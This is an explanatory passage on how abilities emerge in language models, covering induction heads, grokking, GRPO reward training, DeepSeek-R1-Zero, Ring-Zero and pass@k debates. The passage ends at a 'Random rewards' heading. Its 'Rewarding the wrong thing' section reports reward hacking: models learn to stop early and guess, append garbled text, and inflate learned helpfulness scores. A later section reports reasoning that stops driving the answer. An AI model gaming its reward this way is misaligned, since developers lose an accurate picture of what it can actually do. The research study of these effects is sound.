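Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th token of a passage and the 500th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it jumped to about 0.4, which means the model gave the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Text repeats itself so often that the change also appeared as a bump in the overall loss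 curve. The reasoning in the addition example implies that this is an exception, because few skills affect enough tokens to be visible in the average.

Some predictions got worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicted "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", so its loss rose when the text had "Mrs Potter" instead.

Timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so the researchers tested this by altering the models. An ordinary one-layer Transformer can't form an induction head, which needs information from an earlier layer, and such models never showed the jump. The researchers then changed the design slightly so that a single head could use the preceding token as well as the current one. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context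 learning, and almost eliminated it in the simplest ones.

### Delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right, which researchers call "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in one-layer Transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon got every training example right but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when their accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

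By examining the parameters, the researchers worked out how a trained network does the sum. It treats numbers as angles on a circle, where going all the way round corresponds to adding 113:

1. It converts each input into the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to the number.
2. It combines them using school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the angle for the sum.
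3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is highest when c is correct.

On a circle that makes one full turn every 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up scores from five circles that turn at different speeds, or frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others.

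Knowing the method allowed them to follow its development with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Together they divide training into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on new pairs |
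|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms and restricted loss starts to fall | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises suddenly |

The network improved at the general method for thousands of passes while its test score stayed flat, because the memorised solution was still interfering with its answers to new pairs. The score jumped only after weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training, had removed most of the memorised solution. This differs from the metric objection, in which a strict scoring rule hides gradual progress, because the loss on new pairs is a smooth measure and it also stayed high.

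### Combining skills

Both mechanisms explain a single skill, but many tasks need several at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that falling loss is enough to imply growing competence at combinations, including ones that never occurred in the training text. They don't model how training works. They take the scaling laws as given and add some assumptions about language:

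- Understanding a piece of text takes several skills, which nature picks at random.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text.
- A model's average error on those questions closely tracks its excess loss, meaning the part above the floor.

Their example of excess loss is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that gives each group a 50% chance of being "they" has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the question of who feared violence. All of that loss is excess because a human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen, so such mistakes should eventually disappear as the loss falls.

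Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills. Because the skills are mixed at random, the mistakes can't all fall on one large group of skills. Arora and Goyal's basic theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on at most about 31% of the texts that need each one.

If scaling halves the excess loss, the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts. If we then join the texts two at a time, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, and each one uses sixteen random skills, or eight random pairs. These are the same numbers as before, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs. Halving the excess loss again extends it to groups of four, and a third halving extends it to groups of eight.

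Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model that is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills after training on 10 trillion. There are about 10³² such groups, so the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

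This is a useful answer to the claim that models only repeat combinations they have seen, but it proves less than it appears to. In the proof, two skills can count as a pair when each belongs to a different half of a joined text. A model could therefore pass by handling two unrelated passages separately, which is easier than using both skills on one problem. The guarantee also covers only texts of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't conflict with the models' failure to sort lists in obscure programming languages. The three halvings in the illustration would take about a million times the compute, since each multiplies both parameters and data by ten.

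The argument doesn't depend on abrupt learning, because Arora and Goyal measure competence as a success rate that rises gradually. They prefer the term "slow emergence".

### From small networks to large ones

There is evidence for the general idea that local gains at different times add up to a smooth curve in models as large as Wang's, which have 6 billion parameters. Those models are large enough that it is reasonable to assume the same of bigger ones, though nobody has published a comparable analysis of a leading company's model.

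Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence for induction heads as causal in small models, but their evidence in large ones is mostly correlational. They had only 15 snapshots of each large model's training and did not switch off heads in their full-scale models. Something else that forms at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of different layers, could explain part of the jump.

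Later work fills some of this gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three language models and asked them to continue artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had other ways of doing the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The timing of the jump is less likely to carry over to other models, because it depends on how developers train the model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form more slowly when the training passages are longer.

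Grokking is the least representative of these cases. It required a small, fixed set of examples, thousands of passes through them, and weight decay or something similar. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared, although performance on training and test examples still improved sharply. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later.

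In language models too, a mechanism could develop before any test detects it. Making use of that possibility is hard, because Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had reverse-engineered a trained network by hand, and even then they couldn't use the measures to predict when the jump would come. Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two that Transformers use for modular addition, the "Clock" and the "Pizza". A measure designed for one of them might not change while a network was learning the other.

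## How training on rewards produces reasoning

Induction heads and the circuit for modular addition form while a network learns to match supplied text or answers. Reward training checks only the final answer, so the model has to find the steps to it on its own. The method used to train DeepSeek-R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One step of GRPO

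GRPO repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at one question. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A check gives each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage, A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

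Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and two of them reach 408. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 5 | 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 448 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
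| 7 | 340 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 407 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the others.

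For the last step, the software maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the attempt's new probability divided by its old one, and D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. The settings ε and β control how cautious the update is. With ε at 0.2, the first term for a correct attempt grows from 1.73 to 2.08 as the attempt's probability rises by 20%, and then stops growing. This cap keeps the model from changing too much based on a single group.

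Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixes, the mistake becomes more likely along with everything else. The method works because, on average over many attempts, steps that tend to lead to right answers gain more probability than they lose.

### When no attempt succeeds

If all eight attempts are wrong, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the group gives no information about how to solve the problem, even if some attempts came close. A group with eight right answers gives no information either.

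The chance that a group of attempts is useful depends on how often the model already succeeds. With 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem one time in ten gets at least one success in 81% of groups. The figure falls to 15% for a model that succeeds one time in a hundred, and to 1.6% for one time in a thousand. Reward training therefore starts from a pretrained model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several base models before any reward training and found that all of them produced some correct answers to competition mathematics problems within eight attempts.

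A problem that is too hard to give a training signal now may give one later, because what a model learns from easier problems can raise its success rate on harder ones. Developers therefore match problems to the model's current level, often starting with easy ones. Making more attempts at each problem also helps. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,600 attempts would include at least one correct answer about 80% of the time. If reward training failed to produce a skill, it may only have needed a better order of problems or more attempts at each one.

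### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained alongside DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe applying GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

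The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. There were two rewards, with equal weight:

- **Accuracy.** For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, software ran the code against a set of tests.
- **Format.** The model had to put its reasoning between two markers.

Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts.

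On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to 23. Taking the most common answer across many attempts raised this to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the human competitors' average. DeepSeek's longer account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also breaks down results by difficulty on a separate set of mathematics problems. The model soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems, and its score on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

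DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the first step. Nobody had asked for this behavior or rewarded it directly. It presumably became more common because the model reached the right answer more often when it caught its mistakes.

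Some of the measurements make the change look more dramatic than it was. DeepSeek counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training, but longer answers contain more of every word. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first and spiked after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of what looks like a sudden discovery by the model.

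DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read, and it was weak at tasks like writing. DeepSeek-R1 fixed much of this with the alternating rounds of imitation and reward training described earlier. The first round of imitation lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later rounds raised it to 79.8%, barely above the score of the purely reward-trained model. On a Chinese mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8%, below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 88.1%.

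### Where the self-checking came from

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!", "wait" and "verify the problem". Nearly all the other base models they tested did the same. Self-checking was more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers than in the base model's, but the answers that contained it weren't necessarily more accurate.

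This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about the training data and toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after comments from peer reviewers.

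At least for self-checking, the reward training made an existing habit much more common. The result matters because a model that solves 23 of 30 problems is very different from one that solves 5. Researchers disagree about whether such training can also create an ability that the base model lacked entirely.

Longer answers are not clear evidence of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that common versions of GRPO divide each attempt's effect by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall.

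### Ring-Zero

Most experiments of this kind use small models because of the cost. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reward training to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The paper compared this model with one of 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active, given the same training.

The larger model learned more from each step. It scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one had reached only about 72% after 5,200. This advantage is per step, not per unit of compute. If the attempts were about equally long, the larger model's training took roughly six times as many operations.

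Scale also made some hand-designed help unnecessary. The smaller model needed an extra reward, designed by the researchers, to lay out its work clearly and check it. The larger model did both without one, and it often tried a second method to confirm an answer. Tang and colleagues see this as confirming the bitter lesson, though their own recipe still had plenty of structure, including a length limit that rose gradually and a switch from easy to hard problems. The model also wrote remarks like "brain fart" and "nailed it", which they suspect came from internet forums in the pretraining text.

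They describe two phases of training, based on the model's average score on a single attempt and its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is correct. In an early "discovery" phase, both rose, so the model was solving problems it previously couldn't solve even with a thousand tries. Then, in a "sharpening" phase, pass@1024 levelled off while the single-attempt score kept rising, so the model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

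After the first round of reward training, the researchers collected the shortest correct solutions that the model had written, cut out the redundant parts and fine-tuned the original base model on them. A second round of reward training followed. The table gives scores on AIME 2026, on another student competition called HMMT, and on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems:

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
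|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, reward training | 65.3% | 50.3% | – |
| 104 billion parameters, imitating the larger model's solutions | 78.0% | 62.6% | – |
| 1 trillion parameters, first round of reward training | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| The same, after imitating its own shortened solutions | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| The same, after a second round of reward training | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
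| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

Tang and colleagues call the final results competitive with leading models, which is fair for AIME but generous for the harder tests. In the second row, the smaller model gained more from copying the larger one's solutions than from its own trial and error, even though reward training is supposed to free a model from imitation. Copying still requires a source of solutions, and the larger model found these through reward training.

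The model's worst flaw was writing too much. Its answers to easy problems kept getting longer even after it was solving them every time. In tests on the smaller model, doubling the length limit from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely improved the reward. The first round's training objective encouraged long answers by giving longer attempts more weight. The second round's objective removed that weighting.

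### How results grow with compute

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward training took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which is 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. Developers have since used far more compute for this stage. OpenAI, for example, used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. This makes it valuable to predict how much a model will improve with further reward training.

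Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far. The ceiling is the score the run would approach with unlimited compute, the midpoint is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A power law like those used for pretraining loss fit less reliably, since a score can't rise above 100%.

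Experiments testing the formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. Models were scored on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

Some choices in training mostly change how high the curve goes, and others mostly change how fast it gets there:

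| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Longer limit on reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More questions per step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More exact arithmetic in the network's last layer | Higher ceiling |
| Form of the training objective | Higher ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while the model is still training on earlier ones | Faster progress |
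| How the software scales advantages and averages over tokens | Mostly the speed, and only slightly |

The most surprising effect comes from the precision of the arithmetic. The software that writes attempts and the software that trains on them round numbers slightly differently, so they disagree about how probable each token was. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Someone who saw the first run level off might have concluded that the model couldn't improve further, but rounding error was part of the obstacle.

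However, whether a choice affects the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the more exact arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was good, though it still helped a larger model.

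Two of the choices in the table look worse at first and better later, the pattern Chung described for methods with less built-in structure. A developer who compares recipes only in short runs may therefore pick the wrong one. Fitting a curve to each run reduces that risk, but only if the early part of the curve is enough to estimate the ceiling.

It often may not. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a study from October 2026, notes that the plateau typically appears only late in training, well beyond what most researchers can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule that several other studies from 2026 use, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Take an S-curve with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours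 and a B of 2:

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Same gain for every doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 64% |
| 16,000 | 59% | 76% |

The two rules are too close to tell apart in the first three rows, but they differ by 17 points in the last. In the 2026 study, predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning varied more. The largest test by Khatri and colleagues also covered a single doubling. Forecasts for reward training still have a much shorter range than scaling laws for pretraining loss, which have held over many orders of magnitude.

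### Rewarding the wrong thing

A model trained on rewards learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Ring-Zero is a good example because its reward was one point for a correct answer plus one for the right format.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem too long to finish within the token limit. Seven hit the limit and earn nothing. The eighth stops early and writes a wrong guess in the proper format, which earns one point. The average reward is 0.125, so the guess has an advantage of 2.65, and training makes the model more likely to stop early and guess.

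The trained model did behave this way. One problem asked how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. After some reasoning, the model wrote that it would make "an educated guess" and answered 20, which counts only the smallest triangles. The right answer is 110. Guessing is a sensible response to the incentive, since an unfinished attempt gets no reward and a guess might be right.

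The researchers closed another loophole during testing. An early version of the format rule covered only the reasoning and not how the response should end, and the model began adding endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter version gave credit only if the response stopped after the answer.

DeepSeek met the same problem when it trained a model using a neural network to score how helpful the model's answers were. The scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. Many tasks, however, have no reliable rule that could score answers instead.

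### Right answers without sound reasoning

Even a perfect check on the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to it during reward training. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and applied two tests before and after:

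- **Does the model use its reasoning?** They cut the chain of thought off at successive points and measured how probable the final answer already was. If it was just as probable near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning had made no difference.
- **Is the reasoning enough to reach the answer?** They deleted the answer from the chain of thought and gave what was left to another model, once with the question and once without. If the second model's answer changed when it couldn't see the question, the reasoning had left something out.

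Reward training improved accuracy, but the model relied less on its reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its reasoning became less sufficient for reaching the answer on 17. On 18 tasks, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. On a matrix-rearranging task, for example, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results.

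This is probably because the model didn't need to reason. On the tasks where both measures were low at the end, training it to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Written reasoning may therefore matter more on problems like those in AIME, which are probably too hard for a small model to answer directly. However, these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and mostly simple puzzles.

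Yu and colleagues found two remedies. A small amount of fine-tuning on good examples of reasoning, before the reward training, improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without needing any examples, and gave the same accuracy as rewarding the answer alone.

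## Whether reward training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

Reward training can only reinforce attempts that a model already makes. Some researchers therefore argue that it only makes a model more reliable at what the base model could sometimes do. Others report skills in reward-trained models that they could not elicit from the base model. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems.

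### One attempt or a hundred

The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p. They sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one:

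pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After reward training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
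| 5 | 41% | 70% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 70% |

The trained model is far better when each model gets one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at twelve attempts. The trained model is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. A hundred attempts from the base model help only someone who can tell which is right, for instance by running a program against a set of tests.

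### The crossing in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. This happened in every family of models they tested, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

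In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO, and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
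| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reward training, the model could solve a slightly narrower range of problems, even among those it trained on. But the drop was less than one point after 150 steps, and models trained with three of the six algorithms tested did slightly better than the base model when given 256 attempts at each new problem. The evidence is stronger that reward training did not noticeably widen the range.

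Results on individual problems also suggest that reward training brings out existing abilities. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

A likely cause is that training seldom reinforces a rare solution, because most groups of attempts don't contain it. Training on other problems also makes the model use its most common methods even more often. Yue and colleagues tried to undo this by sampling from the trained model more randomly, which helped a little but did not close the gap.

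By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every value of k. The network could therefore learn abilities that reward training on its own attempts had not produced.

### Counting only sound reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also sound. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reward-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024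 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer should favour sound reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time while the others do so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.44, so a sound attempt has an average advantage of +1.46 and an unsound one −0.36. Training then makes sound reasoning more common. This effect depends on the gap between 90% and 10%. On puzzles that a model can answer without reasoning, like many of those Yu and colleagues used, the gap nearly disappears, so training hardly favours sound reasoning.

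Even under the stricter rule, the trained model showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva, which has many physics problems. The model that judged the solutions had only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its verdicts by hand, but it had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and might favour solutions written in R1's style.

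Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. Luck is an even less likely explanation for their programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests. Lucky answers probably account for some, but not all, of the crossing in mathematics.

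### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), which presents a method for prolonged reward training, suggests that earlier runs may have stayed within a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin. It reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss on pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron improved pass@k for k up to 1,024. Ring-Zero's early discovery phase, in which pass@1024 rose, also fits this reply. Longer training alone can't be the answer, since the 7-billion-parameter model in the table lost more coverage the longer it trained.

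Problems that the model never solves are a more basic obstacle, because a group with no correct attempt gives no training signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled this directly. They ran three rounds of the following steps:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem, to find out which ones it solves easily, rarely or never.
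2. Pick ten problems that it rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to them.
3. Apply GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

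Some of the 226 may be luck, because a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any 256. The baseline scores also look suspiciously low. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues trusted to check competition solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Something in the test setup, such as a length limit, may have kept it from finishing. Since the recipe includes a teacher's solutions, the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that imitation widens the range of problems a model can solve. It suggests that a few well-chosen examples may be enough for a model to produce correct answers that reward training can reinforce.

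### New combinations of known skills

Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented string functions instead. One function might reverse a string and another might double every letter, so applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model what each function does, then applied reward training to problems that combine two functions.

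The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not seen combined. Reward training included no problems with three functions, but the model's score on them rose from near zero to about 30%. On problems with four functions, it reached about 15%. Next-token training on the same data produced no such gain. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

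Reward training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results hold only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k, which leaves little room for new abilities to appear. This fits MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which the base model in Yue's experiment solved 96.2% when given 256 attempts at each.

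Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a Transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they could audit every step it wrote, and then rewarded only correct final answers. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which describes the same setup, reports that the reward-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

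Other experiments disagree:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems. Reward training extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts, but only if fine-tuning had already included two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reward training but struggled to combine them. On problems that needed a new strategy, scores stayed near zero in most settings.
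- Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write small programs that transform grids. The ability to combine operations came from the fine-tuning examples, and reward training maintained it without extending it to deeper combinations.

Reward training may need an initial success to reinforce, which would explain most of these results. If a model occasionally solves a two-part problem, training can make it do so more often and extend the skill to longer chains, but a model that never solves one gives training nothing to reinforce. None of these experiments tested this explanation across all the tasks. Ma and Anand's result fits it least well, since their models could already combine operations but still did not learn to solve deeper combinations.

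### Changing a few of the base model's decisions

Pass@k compares the two models' results but not what they do differently. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the difference by altering the base model's output as it wrote. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reward training had raised the score on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Each change to the base model tests one explanation of that gain:

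| Change to the base model | Score on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Make likely text even likelier, at selected positions | 9.8% | None |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, and take its own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Take the trained model's top choice wherever they differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | None (it got worse) |

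The first row is a test of whether reward training only sharpens the base model's existing preferences. A fuller version of the same method, applied to whole answers, recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and the second row shows how much of the gain comes from that opening alone. The last row is a test of whether the gain comes from words of self-doubt, such as "Wait". The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, but in a related test that forced the word in, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, so what mattered was pausing at the right moment.

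The most successful change replaced about 4% of tokens, and the base model wrote the rest. Most of the skill needed for each step was therefore already in the base model. But 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 replacements, and each one affects everything that follows. Most of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and none of the simple rules that Zhang and colleagues tried reproduced the effect of these replacements.

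With 256 attempts each, the combination of the base and trained models also solved more problems than the trained model alone, 67.5% against 61.4%. The base model alone solved 61.6%, though the difference between it and the combination could be due to chance. So a model can gain most of the accuracy from reward training without losing variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never reach. Using the combination also requires running both models at every token.

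### Random rewards

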